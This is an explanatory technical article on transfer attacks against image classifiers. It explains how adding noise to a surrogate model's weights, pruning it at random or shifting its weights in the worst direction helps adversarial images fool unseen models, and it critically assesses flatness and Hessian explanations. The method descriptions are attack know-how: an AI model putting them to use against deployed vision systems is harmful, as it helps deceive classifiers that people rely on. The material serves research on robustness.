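# Perturbing a surrogate model's weights to make adversarial examples transfer, and the Hessian evidence for it

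## Transfer attacks and the loss surfaces they depend on

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, altered slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named these inputs and found that they transfer, meaning that an image that fools one neural network will sometimes fool another with a different architecture or training data. An attacker can therefore prepare the image on their own model and send it to a system whose internals they have never seen.

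Adversarial examples transferred unevenly from the start. In one of Szegedy and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, images that fooled a small network every time fooled a somewhat larger one only 6.6% of the time. Random noise about 1.7 times as large as the adversarial changes never fooled the larger network, and noise about five times as large fooled it 4.3% of the time, so 6.6% was still a real effect. Much research since then has tried to raise transfer rates. One family of methods changes the weights of the attacker's own model, at random or in a deliberately bad direction, before or during the attack. Its proponents attribute the gains to the shape of the loss surface, arguing that attacks from flatter surfaces work better on unseen models.

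### What the attacker has, and how success is scored

The attacker has full access to one model, the surrogate, including its architecture and weights, and can therefore compute its gradients. The attacker wants to fool a second model, the target, but cannot query it, and so cannot learn from the labels or confidence scores it would return for trial images.

Some earlier work let the attacker query the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attacker who uses the target's answers to train a substitute for it. With 800 queries, this attack reached misclassification rates of 96.19% on a commercial classifier from Amazon and 88.94% on one from Google. Without queries, the attacker cannot fit the surrogate to the target and has to rely on similarities that come from the two models performing the same task.

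To score an attack, researchers make an adversarial example from each of $N$ test images, feed them to the target, and count the share it gets wrong:

$$\text{transfer success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\right]$$

Here $f$ gives the target's predicted label and $y_i$ is the true label. Any wrong label counts as a success, whereas a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label and is reported separately. An image that the target already misclassifies would count as a success even without the perturbation, so some studies, but not all, exclude such images. *LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) attacks only images that all eight of its targets classify correctly.

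### Climbing the surrogate's loss

Write $L(x, y; w)$ for the surrogate's loss, a number that is large when the model with weights $w$ gives little probability to the correct label $y$ of image $x$. Training lowers the loss by changing $w$. The attack raises it by changing $x$, within a budget $\epsilon$:

$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(x', y; w), \qquad B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

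The norm ball $B_\epsilon(x)$ contains every image whose distance from the original image $x$ is at most $\epsilon$ under a chosen norm. The norm here is the largest change to any single pixel, so the ball is a box. A common value of $\epsilon$ is 16/255, which is a change of 16 on the unscaled pixel range of 0 to 255.

Nobody can solve this maximisation exactly for a deep network, so attackers follow the gradient, the list of slopes that records how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases:

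$$\nabla_x L = \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_d}\right)$$

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed doing this in a single step with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). If the loss were linear around $x$, the best way to use the budget would be to change every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Each change is tiny, but a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the effects on the loss add up.

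Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned the single step into a loop, which later papers call iterative FGSM or I-FGSM. Starting from the original image, each round goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the current image.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry, so that a pixel with a faint slope moves as far as one with a steep slope.
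3. Add $\alpha$ times these signs to the image. With $T$ rounds, $\alpha$ is often $\epsilon/T$.
4. Project the result back into the norm ball, by clipping any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. Clip to the legal range of pixel values too.

In one line, with $\Pi$ for the projection:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\big(x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y; w))\big)$$

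If $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, the image cannot leave the $\epsilon$-ball in $T$ rounds, so clipping to $\epsilon$ has an effect only for larger steps. Kurakin and colleagues left $w$ out of their formulas because they held the weights fixed, whereas weight perturbation changes them.

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) added momentum to the loop by replacing the current gradient with a running sum, $g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \nabla_x L / \|\nabla_x L\|_1$, in which older gradients fade by a factor of $\mu$ each round. The sum steadies the attack's direction, and the resulting method, MI-FGSM, won both the untargeted and the targeted attack tracks of the contest described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018).

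In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran all three attacks on the same 1,000 images, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten rounds for the iterative attacks. The surrogate was ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks with different designs, and ViT is a vision transformer.

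| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |

Going from one step to ten doubles the success rate on the surrogate and lowers it on all three unseen networks. Dong and colleagues had found the same pattern with Inception v3 as the surrogate. I-FGSM raised success there from 72.3% to 100%, while success on Inception v4 fell from 28.2% to 22.8%. They attributed this to the iterative attack dropping into poor local maxima and overfitting the surrogate. Just as a model overfits when it learns quirks of its training data that new data do not share, the attack overfits when it exploits quirks of the surrogate that other models do not share.

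Some of the benchmark's other figures may also be inflated by images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. Wang and colleagues also tested a network trained with adversarial examples, which misclassified 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6% of the images under the three attacks. The rates barely differ even though the attacks are very different, so they probably include many such images.

Transfer can fail even when the surrogate and target share an architecture. Gubri and colleagues used I-FGSM to craft adversarial images on one ResNet-50 and tested them on another, trained separately. Only 45.3% of the images fooled the second ResNet-50, and 5.3% fooled Inception v3.

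### Overfitting with four pixels

A logistic regression model with four inputs is enough to show the problem. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that for logistic regression the sign step is exactly the most damaging one, not an approximation. The model computes a score $s = w \cdot x$ and assigns class $+1$ if the score is positive. When the correct class is $+1$, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-s})$.

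Let the surrogate's weights be $(4, 4, 4, 4)$ and the target's $(4, 4, 4, -4)$, so the models differ only in the last weight. The image is $(0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0)$, with pixel values measured from mid-grey so that they can be negative. Both models classify it correctly, with a score of 2.8 and a loss of 0.06.

We run I-FGSM on the surrogate with $\epsilon = 0.25$, in ten steps of 0.025. Each step lowers all four pixels, and the surrogate's score drops by 0.4. It reaches zero at the seventh step and ends at $-1.2$, with a loss of 1.46. On the target, lowering the fourth pixel raises the score and partly offsets the other three changes, so the score drops by only 0.2 a step and ends at 0.8. The target still classifies the image correctly, with a loss of 0.37.

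Another image within the same budget fools both models. Lowering the first three pixels by 0.25 and leaving the fourth unchanged gives a score of $-0.2$ on both. But the surrogate's loss on that image is only 0.80, so an attack that maximises the surrogate's loss will instead choose the image with a loss of 1.46, which does not transfer. The extra loss comes from a weight that the target does not share.

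The linear model oversimplifies in one respect. Its slopes never change sign, so ten small steps reach the same corner of the box as one large one. In a deep network, the gradient changes direction as the image changes, and each further step can fit the image more closely to bends in the surrogate's loss that other networks lack. That would explain why I-FGSM transfers worse than FGSM in the table.

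### Two surfaces, and what flat means on each

The loss $L(x, y; w)$ depends on the image and on the weights. Varying $w$ with the images fixed gives the weight-space surface, which training descends. Varying $x$ with the weights fixed gives the input-space surface, which the attack climbs. Either surface can be called "flat", so a claim about flatness is hard to assess unless it is clear which one it concerns.

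Flatness means that a small move changes the loss only a little. In weight space, a common way to measure its opposite, sharpness, is the rise in loss at the worst point nearby:

$$\max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} L(x, y; w + v) - L(x, y; w)$$

An adversarial example works only if its loss stays high, so the matching quantity in input space is the largest fall in loss within distance $\rho$ of the example, $L(x^{adv}, y; w) - \min_{\|n\| \le \rho} L(x^{adv} + n, y; w)$.

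Curvature gives another measure. Where the gradient records slopes, the Hessian records how the slopes themselves change. It is the matrix of second derivatives, which one can take with respect to the weights, as here, or with respect to the pixels:

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i \, \partial w_j}$$

An eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction $u$ that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning (it may reverse it), and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the factor:

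$$H u = \lambda u$$

That factor is the curvature along $u$. A move of length $r$ in that direction changes the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda r^2$, on top of whatever the slope contributes. The top eigenvalue $\lambda_{max}$ is the curvature in the most curved direction. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, which always equals the sum of the curvatures over all directions:

$$\mathrm{tr}(H) = \sum_i H_{ii} = \sum_i \lambda_i$$

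The top eigenvalue and trace of the Hessian $H$ describe the effects of different weight perturbations. At a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero, the worst small step of length $\rho$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2 \lambda_{max}$. A random step of the same length raises it on average by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\, \mathrm{tr}(H)/p$, where $p$ is the number of weights. If the loss curves in only a few directions, the worst step can raise it sharply while a random step barely changes it. These estimates may not hold for adversarial examples, which often lie at the edge of their norm ball, where the slope is not zero and can matter more than the curvature.

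The two surfaces can differ a great deal, as they do for the four-pixel surrogate. In logistic regression each Hessian has a single non-zero eigenvalue, so its top eigenvalue equals its trace. This value is $\sigma(s)\sigma(-s)\|w\|^2$ in input space and $\sigma(s)\sigma(-s)\|x\|^2$ in weight space, where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. At the image that I-FGSM produced, the values are 11.4 and 0.012. They have different units, so their ratio is not a useful measure of relative sharpness. But the input-space curvature scales with the squared length of the weight vector, and the weight-space curvature with that of the image, so a model with a flat weight-space surface need not have a flat input-space surface. Whether the two go together in deep networks has to be measured. A network with 25 million weights has a weight-space Hessian with 625 trillion entries, so researchers estimate its eigenvalues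 without writing out the matrix.

### Where the idea of flat minima comes from

The argument that flatness helps adversarial examples transfer is adapted from an older argument about training, with the surrogate model in place of the training data and the unseen target model in place of the test data.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. They argued that flat minima should generalise better because they have simpler descriptions. Many weights at a flat minimum need only a few digits, whereas weights at a sharp minimum must be stated to high precision, so the flat solution takes fewer bits to describe. They tested this on a small noisy task where no method can achieve an error rate below 9.27%. Ten networks trained to seek flat minima ended within 0.25 percentage points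 of that floor, and ten trained by ordinary backpropagation ended 1.10 to 1.37 points above it.

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, applied the idea to larger networks and stated it in terms of the Hessian. At sharp minima the Hessian has a significant number of large positive eigenvalues, while at flat minima it has numerous small ones. They trained six networks with small batches (256 examples per update) and with large ones (a tenth of the training data). Large batches lowered test accuracy by up to about five points. Computing the eigenvalues would have taken too much computation, so they measured sharpness by how far the loss could rise within a small box around each solution. For one network on the CIFAR-10 image set, the sharpness score was 28.6 with small batches and 707.2 with large ones.

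Changing the batch size changed both sharpness and accuracy, so the correlation does not show whether one caused the other. Keskar and colleagues also found that data augmentation and adversarial training narrowed the accuracy gap while the minima stayed relatively sharp, which counts against a tight link between sharpness and accuracy.

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) made flatness a training objective in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. Their method, SAM, lowers the highest loss within a small norm ball around the current weights. It cut one network's CIFAR-10 test error from 2.2% to 1.6%, and they report gains on many other tasks.

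In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) had already raised a serious objection to the idea. Networks with rectifier units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) have symmetries that make most definitions of flatness unreliable. Multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten changes the Hessian but leaves every prediction the same. Rescaling in this way can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without affecting how the network generalises. The dispute continues, and *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks on which sharp and flat models both generalise perfectly.

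## Adding random noise to the surrogate's weights

The attack in the four-pixel example failed on the target because it exploited a weight that the target did not share. An attacker who cannot see the target cannot tell which weights those are. They can, however, avoid relying on any exact set of weights by changing the weights a little before every step. In the simplest version the changes are random. Starting from a surrogate with trained weights $w_0$, each round goes as follows:

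1. Draw a noise vector $e_t$, with an independent Gaussian number for every weight. Each has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, using the weights $w_0 + e_t$.
3. Move the image one step, exactly as in I-FGSM.
4. Discard the noise, return to $w_0$ and draw again.

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\big(x_t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y; w_0 + e_t))\big), \qquad e_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

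### From noisy weights to a noisy gradient

The noise affects the image only through the gradient. Gubri and colleagues work out how by expanding the gradient to first order in the noise:

$$\nabla_x L(x, y; w_0 + e) \approx \nabla_x L(x, y; w_0) + J e, \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i \, \partial w_j}$$

The entry $J_{ij}$ records how much the slope at pixel $i$ changes when weight $j$ changes. Since $Je$ is a weighted sum of Gaussian numbers, it is Gaussian too, and the attack's gradient is approximately a draw from

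$$\mathcal{N}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y; w_0),\ \sigma^2 J J^\top\big)$$

An attacker could also leave the weights alone and add white noise to the gradient. This gives the same mean gradient as adding noise to the weights, but the covariance is a multiple of the identity matrix, so every pixel's slope varies by the same amount and independently of the others. With noisy weights, a slope varies more the more it depends on the surrogate's exact weights.

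Gubri and colleagues found that adding noise to the weights raised the success rate, but adding white noise to the gradient, at standard deviations from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-2}$, did not raise it on any of their eight targets. They conclude that the improvement depends on the structure of the noise. A plausible mechanism is that successive steps cancel in directions where the slope keeps changing sign from draw to draw, and add up in directions where the slope is stable. More of the final perturbation then lies in directions that do not depend on the surrogate's exact weights. White noise does not have this effect because it disturbs stable and unstable slopes alike.

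The structure comes from the network's layers. In logistic regression, the gradient is always a negative multiple of the weight vector, so white noise on the weights is white noise on the gradient, up to scale, and would not fix the four-pixel attack. In a convolutional network, each filter weight acts at many positions in the image and later layers combine the results, so changing one weight shifts the gradient at many pixels together.

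### The random-directions experiment

Gubri and colleagues call the attack RD, for random directions. They ran it from ResNet-50 surrogates against eight ImageNet networks, using 2,000 test images, a budget of 4/255 and 50 rounds, with new noise drawn in each. They repeated the experiment three times with different surrogates and images. The noise scale was $\sigma = 0.005$. A ResNet-50 has $p = 25{,}557{,}032$ weights, so nearly every draw moves the weight vector a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt{p} = 25$.

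| Target | No noise | Weight noise | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.3% | 60.6% | 15.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 29.6% | 40.5% | 10.9 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 28.8% | 39.9% | 11.1 |
| WideResNet-50 | 31.5% | 44.4% | 12.9 |
| DenseNet-201 | 17.5% | 22.9% | 5.4 |
| VGG-19 | 16.6% | 22.7% | 6.1 |
| Inception v1 | 10.4% | 13.9% | 3.5 |
| Inception v3 | 5.3% | 6.6% | 1.3 |

In percentage points, the gains are largest on the four ResNet-like targets and very small on Inception v3, where the standard deviation over the three runs is 1.0 point without noise and 0.7 with it. The relative gains are much more even, with weight noise raising each success rate by between a quarter and two fifths of its starting value. An increase of that size adds few points when the attack rarely transfers without noise.

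Only a narrow range of noise sizes improved transfer. Too little noise leaves the attack unchanged, and too much presumably makes the surrogate a poor classifier. At the chosen size, fifty noisy copies together classified 76.17% of test images correctly, compared with 76.14% for the original network, so noise that barely affects the predictions can still change the gradients enough to improve transfer.

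Anyone repeating the experiment needs to recompute the averages used by the batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale a network's internal signals using averages recorded during training, which no longer fit once the weights change. Gubri and colleagues recomputed them each time they added new noise, using a pass over a tenth of the training data. Otherwise the noise might have appeared to fail because the averages were out of date. The noise does not depend on the image, so an attacker can prepare the noisy networks once and reuse them.

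### Treating the target as a draw from a distribution

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, arrive at almost the same attack from statistics. Bayesian learning replaces a single trained network with a posterior, $p(w \mid D)$, which says how probable each setting of the weights is given the training data $D$. If the unseen target is one more draw from this distribution, it makes sense to maximise the average loss over it. The attacker estimates that average from $M$ sampled networks:

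$$\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} L(x', y; w_i), \qquad w_i \sim p(w \mid D)$$

By sampling a fresh set of networks in each round, the attacker gets an unlimited supply of surrogates from one trained model.

Most targets can't literally be draws from a distribution over the surrogate's weights. A VGG-19, for example, has no position in the weight space of a ResNet-50. Even when the architectures match, two separately trained networks usually sit at different minima, and Gubri and colleagues remark that it is not obvious why sampling around one minimum should help against a model at another. The Bayesian reading is better taken as a reason to try certain kinds of noise than as an explanation of why they work.

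With no information about the target, Li and colleagues first sample the surrogate's weights from an isotropic Gaussian, $\mathcal{N}(\hat{w}, \sigma^2 I)$, which explores every direction equally. If $\hat{w}$ is the pretrained network, this amounts to RD with several draws per step. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 surrogate, a perturbation budget of 4/255 and six targets of other architectures. As $\sigma$ goes to zero, the attack becomes ordinary I-FGSM. The best $\sigma$, 0.012, raised the average success rate from 43.1% to 57.4%.

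#### Fine-tuning the centre of the distribution

Some of the sampled networks are worse classifiers than the one at the centre. At $\sigma = 0.009$ the worst of 100 draws had an accuracy of 90.59%, against 91.68% at the centre. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tune $\hat{w}$ so that the networks around it also have a low loss. Averaging the training loss over many draws would be slow, so they use only the worst weights within a confidence region of the Gaussian:

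$$\min_{\hat{w}} \ \max_{\Delta w:\ p(\Delta w) \ge \varepsilon} \ \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, y_i; \hat{w} + \Delta w)$$

The density of an isotropic Gaussian depends only on the length of $\Delta w$, so the region is a norm ball, whose radius Li and colleagues write as $\lambda$. To first order, the worst point lies on the ball's edge in the direction of the weight gradient. This is close to SAM, which also lowers the loss at the worst nearby weights. The update to $\hat{w}$ involves the Hessian multiplied by $\Delta w$. Li and colleagues estimate this product from the difference between two gradients at slightly different weights, without forming the Hessian itself. Ten epochs of fine-tuning raised the worst draw's accuracy to 91.91% and the centre's to 92.65%.

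The Bayesian derivation is loose here as well. On ImageNet they set $\lambda = 1$. Even at 0.002, the smallest noise scale in their attacks, a random draw for a ResNet-50 has a length of about 10. A ball of radius 1 therefore contains practically none of the Gaussian's probability and is hard to call a confidence region. In practice the attacker tunes $\lambda$. Increasing it raises transfer up to a point, beyond which success drops sharply.

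#### Learning the shape of the noise

Isotropic Gaussian noise has the same variance for every weight, so in the four-pixel example it would disturb every pixel's slope equally, not just the fourth's. If only the fourth weight received noise, and enough to make its sign nearly random, the fourth pixel would move up and down around its starting value while the other three fell by 0.25. If it ended at its starting value, the result would be the image that fools both models.

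SWAG, an existing method for approximating a posterior, fits a Gaussian to weights recorded at intervals during training. The Gaussian is centred on the average of those weights and takes its covariance from their spread, so a weight that moved a lot receives more noise. Li and colleagues add isotropic noise on top. They found little difference between using the full SWAG covariance and keeping only a separate variance for each weight, so they used the simpler version.

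The table gives the results at each stage. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over six targets, and the ImageNet figures are for I-FGSM from a ResNet-50 with a budget of 8/255.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, I-FGSM | ImageNet, VGG-19 | ImageNet, Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 30.5% | 43.1% | 39.2% | 15.6% |
| Isotropic noise | 36.2% | 57.4% | 66.7% | 31.0% |
| Isotropic noise, fine-tuned | 47.0% | 79.0% | 93.5% | 51.0% |
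| SWAG, fine-tuned | 50.7% | 83.4% | 97.7% | 73.2% |

Across ten ImageNet targets, the full Bayesian attack had an average success rate of 91.3%, against 27.7% for I-FGSM. On seven of those targets, it averaged 92.2% using only a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, while two earlier methods that combined four trained architectures averaged 46.6% and 57.5%.

It is unclear how much of the result in the last row comes from the shape of the noise, because Li and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.05 for fine-tuning with SWAG and 0.001 without it. A high learning rate during extra training can improve a surrogate by itself, as LGV shows.

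Weight noise raised FGSM's success rate, which the first-order explanation does not easily account for, because FGSM takes a single step and so has no steps that can cancel. $Je$ also averages to zero, so averaging the gradient over many noise draws should give the ordinary gradient, to first order. Part of the benefit therefore probably comes from higher-order terms. For the average loss, the leading higher-order term is proportional to the trace of the weight-space Hessian.

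### Adding noise to the image as well

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) extended the method in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* by treating the image as random too, partly because different models preprocess the same image differently. At each step, the attacker draws five networks and five noisy copies of the image and averages the loss over all 25 pairs. The fine-tuning also searches for the worst weights and the worst input noise together. Drawing more networks or more noisy images raised the success rate further.

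The ten ImageNet targets in the new tests included vision transformers and other recent designs, so the averages are lower than the earlier ones and not comparable with them. I-FGSM scored 20.5%, the original Bayesian attack 56.1% and the extended one 75.2%. On CIFAR-10, where there was less room for improvement, the extension raised the score only from 83.4% to 85.5%.

Li and colleagues also varied the two worst-case radii used in fine-tuning, one for the weights and one for the input. These are the average success rates on the ten ImageNet targets:

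| Worst-case perturbation in fine-tuning | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 47.7% |
| Weights only | 55.6% |
| Input only | 74.3% |
| Weights and input | 75.2% |

Worst-case weights add 7.9 points on their own but less than one point once the fine-tuning includes worst-case inputs. Input noise adds 26.7 points on its own. Li and colleagues note that fine-tuning on the worst inputs resembles adversarial training, which changes what a network learns, so these gains are not evidence for weight perturbation. The first row is also far above I-FGSM's 20.5%. Most of the original method's gain on these targets may come from extra training and random sampling, and a smaller part from the search for the worst weights.

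### Removing parts of the network at random

Gaussian noise moves every weight slightly, but one can also make random variants of a surrogate by switching off or rescaling parts of it. Ghost Networks did this in 2018, well before the experiments above. It creates a new variant for each attack step. One way is dropout, which sets randomly chosen internal signals to zero. The other is for ResNets, whose skip connections carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. Ghost Networks multiplies what these connections carry by a random factor, which was between 0.78 and 1.22 in the version that Gubri and colleagues tested.

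Gubri and colleagues got slightly better results with Ghost Networks than with weight noise on all eight targets. The success rate was 63.9% on a separately trained ResNet-50 and 6.8% on Inception v3. They suspect that changes like those in Ghost Networks crudely approximate sampling nearby weights.

*RaPA* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Random Parameter Pruning Attack, which removes individual parameters and is designed for targeted attacks. For each gradient computation, the attack sets each weight in the linear and normalisation layers to zero with a small probability $q$ (0.05 for a ResNet-50 and 0.01 for a vision transformer). In the main experiments, it averages the gradients from five pruned networks before each step.

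Pruning has a theoretical advantage over Gaussian noise because it is unaffected by the layer rescaling behind Dinh and colleagues' objection to flatness. Setting the same weights to zero has the same effect before and after rescaling, while the effect of Gaussian noise of a fixed size changes.

#### Do attacks lean on a few parameters?

Su and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer badly because they depend on a small subset of the surrogate's parameters. They score the importance of each parameter by

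$$I(w_i) = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i^2}\, w_i^2$$

which combines a diagonal entry of the weight-space Hessian with the size of the weight, and estimates how much the loss would change without that weight. Second derivatives for every weight would be too expensive, so in practice they use the square of $w_i\, \partial L / \partial w_i$, which needs only the gradient.

To test the claim, they crafted targeted examples on a ResNet-50 with seven existing methods and with RaPA, then pruned the model and retested the examples on it. Removing the least important 0.5% of parameters lowered the success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. Removing the most important 0.5% lowered it from about 98% to between 16.0% and 51.3% for the existing methods, and to 64.5% for RaPA.

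That is a large effect, but another possible explanation is that a network that has lost its most important parameters is bad at recognising the chosen class in any image, adversarial or not. A further experiment by Su and colleagues makes this more likely. They masked the most important parameters during the attack, which should have helped if reliance on a few parameters were the whole problem, but the results got worse. An attack that randomly resizes the image at each step averaged 42.0% over 16 targets without masking. Masking the top 1% of parameters reduced this to 0.2%, the top 0.1% to 27.7%, the top 0.01% to 36.7% and the top 0.001% to 38.9%. Su and colleagues explain that masking important parameters quickly degrades the surrogate, which is also a reason to doubt the pruning test.

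Their theoretical argument for random pruning has gaps too. For small $q$ they approximate the average loss over random masks as

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \approx L + \frac{q(1-q)}{2} \sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i^2}\, w_i^2$$

and read the added term as a penalty on importance. But pruning also shrinks every weight by a fraction $q$ on average. This contributes a first-order term proportional to $q$, just like the term they keep, and they drop it on the grounds that $q$ is small. The added term is also a penalty only when the attack minimises its loss, as a targeted attack can do with the loss on the chosen label. When an untargeted attack maximises the loss, the same term rewards importance.

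#### Results on targeted attacks

Whatever the explanation, RaPA transfers well. These are average targeted success rates with a budget of 16/255:

| Surrogate | Targets | Best earlier method | RaPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6 transformer-based | 33.3% | 45.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 6 transformer-based | 22.8% | 40.3% |
| Inception v3 | 10 convolutional | 54.9% | 68.0% |
| ViT | 10 convolutional | 40.1% | 51.2% |

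The Inception v3 averages include the surrogate itself, which inflates both figures. Results also vary widely between targets. From a ResNet-50, RaPA succeeded 75.4% of the time on LeViT, a hybrid of convolutional network and transformer, but only 15.6% on CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text. Ghost Networks did much worse than RaPA in the targeted setting. Combined with random resizing, it averaged 29.7% over 16 targets, compared with 42.0% for resizing alone and 72.4% for RaPA.

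The result depends a good deal on which layers are pruned. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, pruning only the batch-normalisation parameters gave 72.1%, almost the full result, while pruning only the convolutional layers gave 65.1%. Each batch-normalisation scale multiplies a whole channel, so setting it to zero removes that channel's signal. On this architecture, RaPA may work more by dropping channels than by pruning scattered weights, which would make it related to dropout.

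As with Gaussian noise, the amount of pruning matters. Higher values of $q$ made the pruned networks differ more from one another but classify less accurately, and attack success peaked at $q = 0.05$. RaPA's advantage was smaller when the attacker had several surrogates. With a single ResNet-50, its success rate on the transformer-based targets was 45.0%, compared with 32.2% for clean feature mixup, an attack that mixes features from other images into the surrogate's layers. With five different surrogates, the rates were 63.3% and 60.7%, as one would expect if random pruning mainly substitutes for the variety that separate networks already supply. In untargeted attacks, where clean feature mixup already averaged 98.2%, Su and colleagues found no meaningful difference.

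## Moving the weights in the worst direction within a norm ball

Random noise tests an adversarial example against typical nearby weights. In a network with millions of weights, almost every draw misses the few directions in which the loss changes fastest. The attacker can instead go straight to the nearby weights that resist the example best, and look for an image whose loss stays high even there:

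$$\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \ \min_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} L(x', y; w + v)$$

The inner minimum is the lowest loss at any weight vector within distance $\rho$ of the surrogate's weights, so an image that keeps this minimum high has a high loss throughout the ball. If the target behaved like some network in the ball, the attack would be certain to raise its loss too. Real targets lie outside any ball small enough to be useful, so the formula, like the Bayesian derivation, is only a reason to try a particular kind of perturbation.

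### The first-order solution

Searching the whole ball is hopeless in 25 million dimensions, but for a small $\rho$ a straight-line approximation will do. Write $g = \nabla_w L(x', y; w)$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Then

$$L(x', y; w + v) \approx L(x', y; w) + g^\top v$$

and the attacker needs the $v$ that makes $g^\top v$ as negative as possible. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never below minus the product of their lengths:

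$$g^\top v \ \ge\ -\|g\|_2 \|v\|_2 \ \ge\ -\rho \|g\|_2$$

Both inequalities become equalities when $v$ points exactly against the gradient and reaches the edge of the ball. The worst perturbation, and the loss there, are therefore

$$v^* = -\rho \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad L(x', y; w + v^*) \approx L(x', y; w) - \rho \|g\|_2$$

Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient of its loss is $g = (3, 4)$, and $\rho = 0.05$. The gradient has length 5, so the perturbation is $-0.05 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (-0.03, -0.04)$. To first order, the loss changes by $3 \times (-0.03) + 4 \times (-0.04) = -0.25$, which equals $-\rho\|g\|_2$.

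The worst perturbation depends on the norm. In the infinity-norm ball, each weight can move independently by up to 0.05, so the worst perturbation is $(-0.05, -0.05)$ and the loss changes by $-0.35$. This is the weight-space version of the sign step in FGSM. Foret and colleagues give the solution for every $p$-norm, and the size of the change in loss is $\rho$ times the $q$-norm of the gradient, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The larger fall here does not make the infinity norm a better choice, because its ball is bigger for the same $\rho$. With $n$ weights, its corners are $\rho\sqrt{n}$ from the centre, which is 0.07 in the two-weight model and about 253 in a ResNet-50.

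The linear approximation ignores curvature. If the loss has curvature $c$ along the gradient, it changes by about $-\rho\|g\|_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2 c$. In the example, a curvature of 20 reduces the drop in loss from 0.25 to 0.225, and a curvature of 200 cancels it. The step is also unreliable where the gradient is close to zero, such as on a clean image that the surrogate classifies confidently, because the formula still moves the weights the full distance $\rho$ in a direction where the loss has almost no slope.

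The random noise that Gubri and colleagues used moves a ResNet-50's weights a distance of about 25 and, to first order, typically raises or lowers the loss by $0.005\|g\|_2$. A worst-case step with $\rho = 0.05$ changes the loss ten times as much while moving the weights 1/500 as far.

### What the step does to the attack

After moving the weights, the attacker computes the image gradient as usual. With $J$ for the matrix of mixed second derivatives from the analysis of weight noise, that gradient is approximately

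$$\nabla_x L(x', y; w + v^*) \approx \nabla_x L - \rho \frac{J g}{\|g\|_2} = \nabla_x \big( L - \rho \|\nabla_w L\|_2 \big)$$

The attack therefore maximizes the loss minus a penalty on the norm of the weight gradient, so a high loss counts for less if a small change in the weights could reduce it. Random noise adds no such penalty to first order, whereas the worst-case step adds it in every round. The worst-case step requires one more gradient computation per round, to obtain $g$.

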